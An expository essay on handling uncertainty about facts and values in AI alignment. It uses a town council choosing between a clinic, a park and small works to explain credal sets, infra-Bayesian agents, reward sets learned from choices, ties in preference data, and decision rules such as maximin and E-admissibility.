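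A mediator who averages their beliefs and their values separately gets a 50 percent chance of ageing and a reward of 5 for either project. The plan is then worth 5 and the centre 8, so the compromise reverses a preference that both residents share. Other compromises have the same problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had already proved the general theorem, which they state in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995). If two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes, then the only probability-utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two pairs. The set of acceptable pairs is therefore not convex, so the usual geometric proofs, which rely on convexity, do not apply.

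The residents' valuations of whole plans can still be averaged, which gives 9 for the conditional plan and 8 for the centre. But this average corresponds to a 50 percent chance that the population ages and a reward function that depends on whether it does, rather than a fixed one. Health gets nine times the weight of recreation if the population ages, and a ninth of the weight otherwise. A system that is uncertain about both facts and values therefore has to keep track of which beliefs go with which values. If it stored an interval for each and combined them freely, the combinations would include someone who wants a clinic but expects the park, and the system would lose the agreement between the residents.

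### Evidence that widens the interval

Learning can make a credal set less precise, an effect that statisticians call dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a coin. Suppose you know nothing about a statement X, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether X is true labels the two sides of a fair coin "X" and "not X", putting whichever is true on the heads side, and then hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 1/2. The coin lands with "X" facing up. This side is heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so the probability of heads now equals the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" had come up, the probability of heads would have had the same range.

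White took this as a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. The writing on the coin seems irrelevant to whether it landed heads, and it is odd to start with a probability of 1/2 if you know it will become the interval from 0 to 1 whatever you see. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the writing is irrelevant only if X has a probability of exactly 1/2, which you had no grounds to assume. The two possible final states also differ, even though their intervals are the same. A distribution that gives X a probability of 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after "X" and 0.1 after "not X", which averages to the original 1/2. Each distribution in the set therefore updates sensibly, and the result looks odd only if you summarise the set by its interval.

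The reply explains the widening, but the widening can still leave the agent worse off. Suppose you can take either a bet that pays 10 on heads or a sure payment of 4. Before seeing the coin, a maximin agent values the bet at 5 and takes it. After seeing either message, it values the bet at 0 and takes the 4. If it has to choose after the toss, it would give up as much as one point to avoid seeing the message. For an agent with a single distribution, free information never lowers expected value, as I. J. Good showed in 1967. The planner's free question about r1 and r2 is an example of his result.

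An interval can also fail to narrow when it should. A planner who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for r1 will keep that full interval after any amount of inconclusive evidence, because Bayes' rule leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and the updated probabilities still cover everything in between. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that slightly stronger starting assumptions can give reasonable results. For example, if the planner starts with 0.1 to 0.9 and gets evidence that is 81 times as likely under r1 as under r2, the interval becomes 0.9 to about 0.999.

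### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single distribution. He imagines someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that they will be offered two bets on a statement H, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga considers it irrational to refuse both.

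Anyone with a single probability for H would accept at least one of the bets, because the first is worth taking if that probability is below 60 percent and the second if it is above 40 percent. But if a credal set gives H anything from 10 to 80 percent, each bet is worth taking under some of those probabilities and not under others. Many decision rules then allow the person to refuse the first bet and, moments later, the second. A stricter rule could replace the interval with its midpoint, 45 percent. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of the interval, because evidence too vague to fix an exact probability should also be too vague to fix $45 as the exact value of a ticket that pays $100 if H is true.

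Elga originally thought that maximin also permits refusing both bets, but he withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin on the same point in *Unsharp sharpness*. The first bet's lowest expected value is −$5, so a short-sighted maximin agent would refuse it. An agent that looks ahead will see that if it accepts the first bet, it will also accept the second, because doing so turns a possible loss into a sure $5. If it refuses the first, it will refuse the second too and end with nothing. It therefore accepts both. Elga adds that maximin has other drawbacks, including that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the coin example.

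Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and object that an argument like Elga's proves too much, since it would also imply that no two goods are ever incommensurable. The success of this reply depends on whether one can accept a rule that lets someone pass up a certain $5. But the dispute is over how to act on a credal set, and a shortage of good rules would not by itself give the planner evidence for an exact probability.

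### Infra-Bayesianism

The same mathematics can describe uncertainty about the world. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework from Vanessa Kosoy's research programme on AI alignment, uses sets of distributions as hypotheses about an agent's environment and evaluates each policy by its worst expected result within a set. It is meant for environments too complex for the agent to model exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single distribution over possible environments, and the usual guarantees that it will learn to predict well assume that the true environment is among them.

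Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the problem with a predictor called Omega, which knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and chooses which one to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A bet wins him $1.10 if he is right and loses him $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever it can, and he has only a one in four chance of being right about both, so his true expected result is a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes in her credal set all the ways Omega might choose the question. Her lower expectation for betting is negative, so she refuses. Bob could also refuse if he believed that his own answer and the true one were not independent, but Gelb regards this as an odd belief about cause and effect.

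Infra-Bayesianism also has its own update rule, which deals with the problem in the coin example. After an observation, the agent keeps a record of the value its plan would have earned if it had seen something else. Suppose it planned to bet on heads whichever message appeared, and now sees "X". If X has probability x, keeping to the plan is worth 5x from the message it saw plus 5(1 − x) from the one it didn't, which totals 5 for every x. Switching to the sure payment is worth 2 + 5(1 − x), which could be as low as 2. The agent therefore keeps to its plan and has no reason to avoid looking at the coin.

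Kosoy argues that an agent that plans for the worst case need not be paralysed by the fact that almost any action could end in disaster. On her account, the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one, so it is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn. Under one hypothesis, for example, the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds might be below some small number. The agent can learn that this holds and plan accordingly, without a full model of the human body.

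### Tests and limits in 2026

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents. They tested them mainly on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with uncertain payoffs. When given a single distribution, the agent behaved identically to a Bayesian one. In another test, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents' choices depended on their priors, and Aryal and colleagues note that a uniform prior would also have led to the second arm.

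They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at that point.

The most informative test had two arms that gave 1 point with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the arm more likely to give a point was also a trap that sometimes deducted 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was more likely to give a point, but none to whether the world was risky. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

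| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. When the prior was correct, the two did equally well in mostly risky worlds, but in mostly safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times higher because it guarded against a trap that was rarely there. The tests cover only small problems in which the state doesn't change, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work at scale.

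*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) asks when an agent can learn in this way with a reasonable amount of computation. In its model, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set over outcomes. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis at the start, then in each round picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows for the chosen arm. The learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices, so its target is the best worst-case reward under that hypothesis. This makes Kosoy's reply precise. The learner can discover which guarantees hold, and needs to be pessimistic only about the rest.

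Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for problems in which rewards and constraints are linear and both the arms and the outcomes form balls. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so running it for a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They first proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

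Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

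In all of this work, the sets represent uncertainty about the world, and the reward function is fixed. The robust-bandit learner sees the outcome of each round and can calculate its reward, so it can find out which guarantees hold. A planner who is unsure whether a clinic would shorten waiting times could learn in the same way, by building one and measuring the queues. But measuring the queues would not show whether shorter waits matter more to the town than a park. The planner needs evidence from people's choices and judgements to learn that.

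## Learning a set of rewards from choices and behaviour

Suppose a resident prefers small works to the clinic. If she ranks projects by a weighted average w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2, where w is her weight on health, small works are worth 4 to her whatever w is, and the clinic is worth 10w. Her preference therefore implies that w is below 0.4, but it is equally consistent with 0.1 and 0.3.

The remaining weights make up a feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the planner's observations. Each observation is a constraint, so the feasible set for several observations is the intersection of their individual sets. A clinic with a large garden scores (10, 5). If the resident also prefers this clinic to the park, then w must be above 1/3, which leaves the range from 1/3 to 0.4.

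### Observations as constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do rather than from comparisons they state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised it in 2000 and recognised that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the demonstrator does. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that fit the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator when rewards depend only on the state.

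Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat demonstrations and comparisons the same way. Each piece of feedback combines an observation with an assumption that links it to the person's reward function. The table applies some of their constraints to the resident.

| Observation | Assumption | Weights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers small works to the clinic | She makes no mistakes | below 0.4 |
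| She picks the clinic from all four projects | Her pick is the best | 0.5 or more |
| She picks the clinic from all four projects | Her pick is within 2 points of the best | 0.4 or more |
| She picks small works over the clinic in 73% of repeated choices | Bradley-Terry formula | exactly 0.3 |

The last row narrows the set most, because the frequency of a noisy choice depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction. But it also relies on the most specific assumption. If her choices were twice as noisy as the formula implies, 73 percent would correspond to a gap of two points, and w would be 0.2. The planner could check the formula by asking her to choose repeatedly between small works and postponement, which differ by one point under every weight. She should pick small works 73 percent of the time if the formula is right and 62 percent if she is twice as noisy.

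Constraints can also contradict each other. A resident who prefers small works to both the clinic and the park would need a weight that is both below 0.4 and above 0.6. The feasible set is then empty, so at least one assumption is false. She may have made a mistake, or she may value compromise for its own sake, which no weighted average of r1 and r2 can express.

If the two answers came from different residents, the planner should intersect each person's constraints separately and keep both people's sets to represent the town.

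Pooled comparisons make this difficult. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed group cannot reveal how preferences vary within it, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose half the residents of one town rank the clinic first, small works second and the park third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise vote splits evenly in both towns, but small works are nobody's first choice in the first town and the first choice of a third of residents in the second.

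### What behaviour leaves open

More data of the same kind may not shrink the feasible set to one function. The resident's ranking of the four original projects changes only when w crosses 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. Her full ranking therefore places w in one of six intervals, and further comparisons between those projects cannot narrow it any more. A planner who knows only her favourite project can tell only whether w is below or above 0.5.

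Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this idea. They start from a behavioural model, a rule that gives the policy a person would follow under each reward function. They group together reward functions that lead to the same policy, and call the set of groups an invariance partition. Observing the policy shows which group contains the person's reward function, but not which function in the group it is.

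Each use of the reward also has a partition, which groups reward functions that lead to the same result. The data are sufficient for that use if every group in the data's partition lies within a single group in the use's partition. The resident's full ranking is therefore enough to find her favourite, but not vice versa. Even when the data are not sufficient in general, a particular observation can happen to be. All the weights below 0.4 favour the park, so a planner who wants only the best of the four projects can stop after the resident's first answer.

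Skalse and Abate work out the partitions for three standard behavioural models. One assumes an optimal demonstrator. The other two assume noisy ones, who take better actions more often or who trade some reward for more varied behaviour. Perhaps surprisingly, the noisy demonstrators reveal more. Their behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change:

- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. The added terms cancel along a path, so every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount.
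- **S′-redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Neither kind of change alters how any two policies rank, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the demonstrator acted. An optimal demonstrator reveals the best policies but usually not how the others rank, except in very simple environments. Even the best policies can be identified with certainty only if the demonstrator uses every optimal action. Otherwise, an observer cannot tell whether an action the demonstrator never took is worse or equally good.

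These guarantees fail when the environment changes. Suppose a building site has an equal chance of staying dry or flooding, and the reward is x if it stays dry and −x if it floods. The average reward is zero for every x, so choices about the site reveal nothing about x. If new drains raise the chance of staying dry to 51 percent, the average reward becomes 0.02x. The site is then worth 20 if x is 1,000 and −20 if x is −1,000, although both values fitted the earlier behaviour equally well. The planner knows that people dislike floods, but not from the observed choices.

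Skalse and Abate prove that this problem occurs generally in all three models. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the feasible set contains reward functions that are as far apart as their measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Small errors in the transition probabilities or discount factor assumed during learning can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This matters for AI systems because a main reason to learn a reward function, instead of copying behaviour, is to use it in new situations.

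### Using the set without guessing

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most reward-learning methods take an arbitrary member of the feasible set, often whichever one the optimization reaches, and treat it as the true reward. Suppose the planner has seen an optimal policy and the method returns a reward of zero for everything. This reward function is in the feasible set, but an optimizer that uses it may pick the worst policy available.

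Lazzati and Metelli instead start from the intended use, which they call the application. An application has a set of possible outputs and a loss L(r, x), the cost of output x if r is the true reward. Because they have no probabilities for the members of the feasible set R, they choose the output whose largest possible loss is smallest:

x* = the x that minimises max L(r, x) over all r in R.

They call the resulting worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. The resident's first answer puts w between 0 and 0.4. The uninformativeness for choosing among the four projects is then zero, because the park is best for every w in that range. But the planner may also want to know how much she prefers the park to the clinic. The difference is 10 − 20w, which lies between 2 and 10. The safest estimate is 6, which is wrong by at most 4, so the uninformativeness is 4.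 An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be wrong by as much as 8.

When the loss behaves like a distance, as it does here, choosing the centre can at best halve the worst-case error. Other applications have no such limit. In the example of the observed optimal policy, the planner can avoid all loss by using a reward function under which only that policy is optimal.

The safest reward function may lie outside the feasible set, as Lazzati and Metelli prove with an example of the same form as the council's. Before the resident answers anything, w could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the council rules out a coin toss, building the clinic or the park could fall 10 points short of the best project, while small works could fall at most 6 short. Small works are therefore the safest choice, though they are not the best project under any weight. A planner who has to give an optimizer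 a single reward function should choose one that puts small works first, even though no such function fits the resident. That function is useful for making the choice, but it would be false to report it as the resident's values.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected reward between the two policies that the feasible set allows, and returns their midpoint. Both searches are convex optimization problems, and the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

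They illustrate it with a simulated road that has three lanes and three kinds of item. Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, are consistent with values from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns 0.2, which is wrong by 0.19, and guarantees an error of at most 0.82. With an arbitrary member of the set, the error could be as large as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does not show which policy Alice prefers, and reporting the estimate of 0.2 without the range would hide this.

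The guarantee also depends on the assumptions behind the constraints. Assuming that the resident's pick is the best project leaves a smaller set than assuming it is within two points of the best, which can reduce the uninformativeness without new data. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that if the stronger assumption is wrong, the error is larger and its size is unknown.

### Demonstrators who all make mistakes

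Allowing for imperfect choices loosens each constraint, but several imperfect demonstrators can still narrow the set. Suppose two experienced planners know the town's values but make mistakes. One would build the clinic and the other the park, and each choice scores at most 2 points below the best option. Choosing the clinic implies a weight of at least 0.4 and choosing the park implies a weight of at most 0.6, so the town's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

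Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this approach for sequences of decisions. Their method turns an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall into a linear constraint on the reward function, then intersects these constraints. They prove that in two situations the resulting set can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal. The first is when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy. The second is when every seriously wrong reward function is excluded by at least one demonstrator's constraint, even if no demonstrator comes close to the best policy.

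They tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that carry an agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. The truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the behaviour together, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, so fitting a single reward can make a common gap in knowledge look like a preference.

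Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of the five demonstrators used one tool correctly and the others incorrectly. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time, up from 64 percent with one. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than chance.

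These gains depend on correct limits. If the town's weight were really 0.7, the park would be 4 points short of the clinic, and a declared limit of 2 would exclude the true weight. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. Their set still contains uninformative functions, such as one that gives everything the same reward. To train a model, they therefore pick the one function that most favours the demonstrators over a weaker baseline policy, which discards the range of rewards that the set had preserved.

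### Forced choices between conflicting values

All these methods assume that the person has a single reward function. If her values are incomplete, forced choices can make her look inconsistent, but the inconsistency may follow a pattern.

Benavoli and colleagues model a person with two utility functions, u1 and u2, who settles each forced choice by averaging them. She intends to put weight t on u1, but the weight she actually uses varies around t from one choice to the next. They draw it from a Beta distribution with strength s, where a larger s means less variation. Let Δ1 be the advantage of option x over option y under u1, and Δ2 its advantage under u2. For large s, their lemma gives

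P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ( [t·Δ1 + (1 − t)·Δ2] / (τ·|Δ1 − Δ2|) ), with τ = √(t(1 − t)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is x's average advantage and the denominator is the amount of noise. The noise is greatest when the two utilities pull strongly in opposite directions.

For a resident with t = 0.55 and s = 100, τ is about 0.05. Between the clinic and the park, Δ1 is 10 and Δ2 is −10. The clinic's average advantage is one point and the noise is also about one point, so she picks the clinic about 84 percent of the time. Small works are better than postponement by one point under both utilities, so their average advantage is also one point, but the noise is zero and she always picks them. A Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce both choice rates, because it gives the same probability to every one-point gap. To match them, it would need a gap of about 1.7 points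 between the clinic and the park and an infinite gap between small works and postponement.

This pattern could help distinguish conflicting values from difficulty in telling options apart. Suppose the council doubles the budget, so that the clinic scores (20, 0) and the park (0, 20). The clinic's average advantage and the resident's noise both double, so she still picks the clinic 84 percent of the time. If her inconsistency came from a fixed amount of noise in judging a single utility, doubling the scores would raise that rate to about 98 percent. The test assumes the planner can scale both projects in a known way, which would be much harder with two essays or two pieces of advice.

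The lemma assumes a particular account of how people resolve conflicts, but Benavoli and colleagues note that other accounts have the same effect. In their model, the apparent inconsistency also affects whether an AI assistant defers to the person.

People can also answer inconsistently without having conflicting values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing these annotators makes sense if they had no opinion, but if they were torn between two values, it excludes people who found the question hard and makes the group's values look more settled than they are.

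### Letting people decline to choose

One remedy is to let annotators answer "tie". Chatbot rankings have often counted a tie as half a win for each side, but since the 1960s statisticians have had models that treat it as a separate outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two of these models.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, adds a threshold η to the Bradley-Terry formula. If x scores Δ points more than y, then

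P(x wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − η))) and P(y wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ + η)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. This is a noisy version of the indifference region. Davidson's model, from 1970, gives the three outcomes probabilities in the proportions

x wins : y wins : tie = exp(r(x)) : exp(r(y)) : ν·exp([r(x) + r(y)]/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, Davidson's model separates the question of whether there is a winner from the question of who it is. Once the ties are set aside, the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula applies. The Rao-Kupper model does not separate in this way.

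The two models can therefore make different predictions. With η = 0.5 and ν = 0.65, both predict a tie about 24 percent of the time when the scores are equal. When the scores differ by two points, the probability of a tie is 11 percent under Rao-Kupper and 17 percent under Davidson. But in both models a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so if residents answer "tie" for the clinic and the park, either model will tend to give the two projects similar scores, just as it would for two identical parks.

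Choice functions avoid that step. A choice function takes a set of options and returns those the person would not reject, which may be more than one. Benavoli and colleagues describe several versions. In one, the resident rejects a project only if another beats it under both r1 and r2, so she keeps the clinic, the park and small works. In another, she keeps only projects that are best under r1 or r2, which are the clinic and the park. Benavoli and colleagues gave a learning system 100 such choices by a simulated person with two utility functions, and it recovered both, apart from changes that would not affect any choice. The system was given the number of functions in advance, and the simulated person followed the model exactly, so real annotators would be a harder test.

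A preference removes reward functions from the set, while an answer of "cannot compare" requires the set to keep functions that favour each option. Suppose the resident's values are incomplete and correspond to a range of weights. She prefers the clinic to postponement, so the whole range lies above 0.3. She cannot compare the clinic with small works, so the range must extend to both sides of 0.4. Its lower end is therefore between 0.3 and 0.4.

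If the form had required her to choose and she had picked small works, the planner would have removed every weight above 0.4. The remaining weights, from 0.3 to 0.4, all rank the park above the clinic, so the planner would have wrongly concluded that she preferred the park.

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, apply a related idea to classification. If 70 percent of annotators choose a label, their method accepts any distribution that gives that label at least 70 percent. It then trains two outputs, one against the least favourable acceptable distribution and the other against the most favourable, and uses the distance between them to measure uncertainty. The method would need changes to handle comparisons between two responses, because if annotators split evenly, it would have to treat one response as the leader and accept any level of support for it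 from 50 to 100 percent, ruling out slightly more support for the other.

### What a tie can mean

People often decline to pick a winner when they are allowed to. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that more than a third of votes in a set of chatbot comparisons named no winner, with 18.7 percent ties and 17.0 percent "both are bad". *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 13,952 comparisons of written arguments, of which 14 percent were ties on logic, 16 percent on dialectic and 18 percent on rhetoric.

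These figures do not measure incomparability. An annotator can choose "both are bad" while still thinking one response is better, because the verdict means only that neither was good enough. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) also finds that ties are 37 percent more likely for very easy questions and 35 percent more likely for highly objective ones. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France, a voter has little reason to prefer either answer, so she can declare a tie without any conflict between her values.

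A tie can mean that two responses are equally good, that the difference is too small to matter, or that the annotator cannot compare them. Benavoli and colleagues' choice functions also cannot distinguish the last two cases from a single pair, since a person with one utility and a threshold returns both options, and so does a person with two conflicting utilities. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" would help only if annotators used them consistently. The small-improvement test could check their answers, but it would add at least two comparisons for every tied pair.

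## Rules for choosing when the rewards disagree

The council may have to decide what to do with the land while the functions in its reward set still disagree. It has four options. The clinic (A) scores 10 for health and 0 for recreation, and the park (B) scores 0 for health and 10 for recreation. Small works (C) score 4 on each, and postponement (D) scores 3 on each. The table gives seven rules for choosing among them. R is the reward set, which contains all weighted averages of r1 and r2, and r(x) is the score of option x under a reward function r in R.

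| Rule | What it chooses | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | every x that no other option beats under all r in R | A, B, C |
| Interval dominance | every x whose highest score is at least as high as every other option's lowest score | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | every x that is best under at least one r in R | A, B |
| Maximin | the x with the highest value of min r(x) over R | C (lowest score 4) |
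| Minimax regret | the x with the lowest value of max [best score under r − r(x)] over R | C (largest regret 6) |
| Averaging | the x with the highest average score, for fixed weights on the members of R | A or B (5 each, with equal weights on r1 and r2) |
| Bewley's rule | the default, unless another option is better under all r in R | C, if the default is D |

An option's regret under r is the difference between its score and the best option's score under r. The largest regret is 6 points for small works, 7 for postponement, and 10 for both the clinic and the park. Checking r1 and r2 is enough, because an option's score under an average of the two is never below the lower of its two scores, and its regret is never above the larger of its two regrets.

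### Ruling options out

If small works beat postponement under every reward function, they dominate it, and no function in the set gives the council a reason to postpone. Hill notes that few people dispute verdicts of this kind. Peter Walley called undominated options maximal and held that a rational agent may choose any of them, as Levi (1999) reports in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*. But dominance may rule out few options, because the more the rewards conflict, the less often one option beats another under all of them. Here it leaves the council with three of its four options.

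Interval dominance uses only each option's range of scores, so it can miss clear cases. The clinic with a little garden, which scores (11, 1), beats the plain clinic under every reward function, but interval dominance keeps both because their ranges, 1 to 11 and 0 to 10, overlap. Interval dominance is faster to compute than dominance, though. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) shows that with n options it requires calculating 2n lowest and highest values, compared with n² − n values for dominance. For a thousand options, that is 2,000 compared with 999,000. He also proves that any option interval dominance discards would fail the dominance and E-admissibility tests too, so a program can use interval dominance as a first filter.

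Levi thought that dominance keeps too many options. He argued that just as nobody should accept a statement they have ruled out as impossible, nobody should choose an option unless it is best under at least one evaluation they still consider permissible. Small works fail this test because either the clinic or the park scores at least 5 under every weighting.

His main example offers a gamble on an event, a gamble against it, and the option to abstain. In the first version, each gamble wins $55 or loses $45. In the second, each wins $45 or loses $55. If the event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, dominance keeps all three options in both versions. But in the first version, one of the gambles always has an expected gain of at least $5, so abstaining is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. In the second, abstaining is best when the probability is between 45 and 55 percent,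 so E-admissibility keeps it.

If small works scored 6 instead of 4, the town would resemble the second version. Small works would be the best option for every weight on health between 0.4 and 0.6, so E-admissibility would keep them. They would still not be best under r1 or r2, which is why E-admissibility uses a convex set, which includes the averages of r1 and r2. Without those averages, the rule would reject a compromise that is best for anyone who cares about health and recreation equally.

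A system cannot apply E-admissibility by comparing options two at a time. If the council could choose only between the clinic and small works, both would be E-admissible, and the same is true of the park and small works. Small works are ruled out only when all three options are available. Seidenfeld points out in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that the E-admissible options in every pair do not generally determine which options are E-admissible in the whole menu.

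### Small works and the coin toss

Maximin and minimax regret both choose small works, which no reward function in the set ranks first. This is a serious objection to both rules if the planner believes that either r1 or r2 is the town's true reward function, because small works then don't have the highest expected reward, no matter what probabilities she gives the two.

If the council is willing to choose between the clinic and the park by tossing a coin, the toss has an expected value of 5 under every reward function, and dominance removes small works. Maximin and minimax regret then both choose the toss, whose largest regret is also 5. Troffaes gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent. Maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 however the coin lands. But choosing randomly between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20 and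 80 percent, gives an expected 2.40 however the coin lands.

An E-admissible option can never lose to a lottery in this way, because if it is at least as good as each of the other options under some reward function, it is also at least as good as any mixture of them under that function. When every lottery over the options is available, dominance and E-admissibility keep exactly the same options. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that these lotteries are available. Levi disagreed, because he regarded cases where they are available as the exception and because Walley's assumption would mean that nobody could ever face a choice between just two options.

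Even if the council can toss a coin, it may have reason to prefer small works. Levi observes that an option's "security level" can mean its lowest expected value or its worst possible outcome. The toss has a higher expected score than small works under both r1 and r2, but once the coin has landed, one side of the town gets nothing it values. A council that wants to avoid this cares about how the final outcomes are distributed between the two sides, which expected scores do not measure.

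### Maximin and its axioms

The standard argument for maximin comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived it from axioms in 1989. They studied acts, which are options whose results depend on unknown facts, and assumed that a person's preferences between them are complete, transitive and continuous. They also assumed that an act is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good whatever the facts are. Their two distinctive axioms are:

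- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is one utility function and one closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The ordinary independence axiom requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed equally with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it because mixing can hedge against the worst case. For example, the clinic and the park each have a lowest score of 0. Mixing the park equally with the clinic raises the lowest score to 5, but mixing the clinic with itself leaves it at 0.

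Maximin gives a complete ranking, and the option it picks, small works, scores at least 4 whichever reward function is right. But it ignores every score except each option's lowest. A project scoring (100, 3.9) would lose to small works because its recreation score is a tenth of a point below 4. The Hurwicz criterion, which Hill describes as apparently less extreme, gives weight α to an option's lowest score and 1 − α to its highest. It prefers the clinic to small works when α is below 0.6, but it still ignores every score between the lowest and the highest.

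A later theorem makes it easier to see how much caution is reasonable. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a person two rankings of acts. The first contains only preferences that she can convince others are right, and it ranks one act at least as high as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The second is complete and contains the choices she will actually make, which others cannot convince her are wrong. Two conditions link the rankings. Consistency means the second ranking keeps every preference in the first. Caution means she chooses a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless the first ranking puts the act at least as high. Under these conditions, her second ranking is maximin over the same set of distributions.

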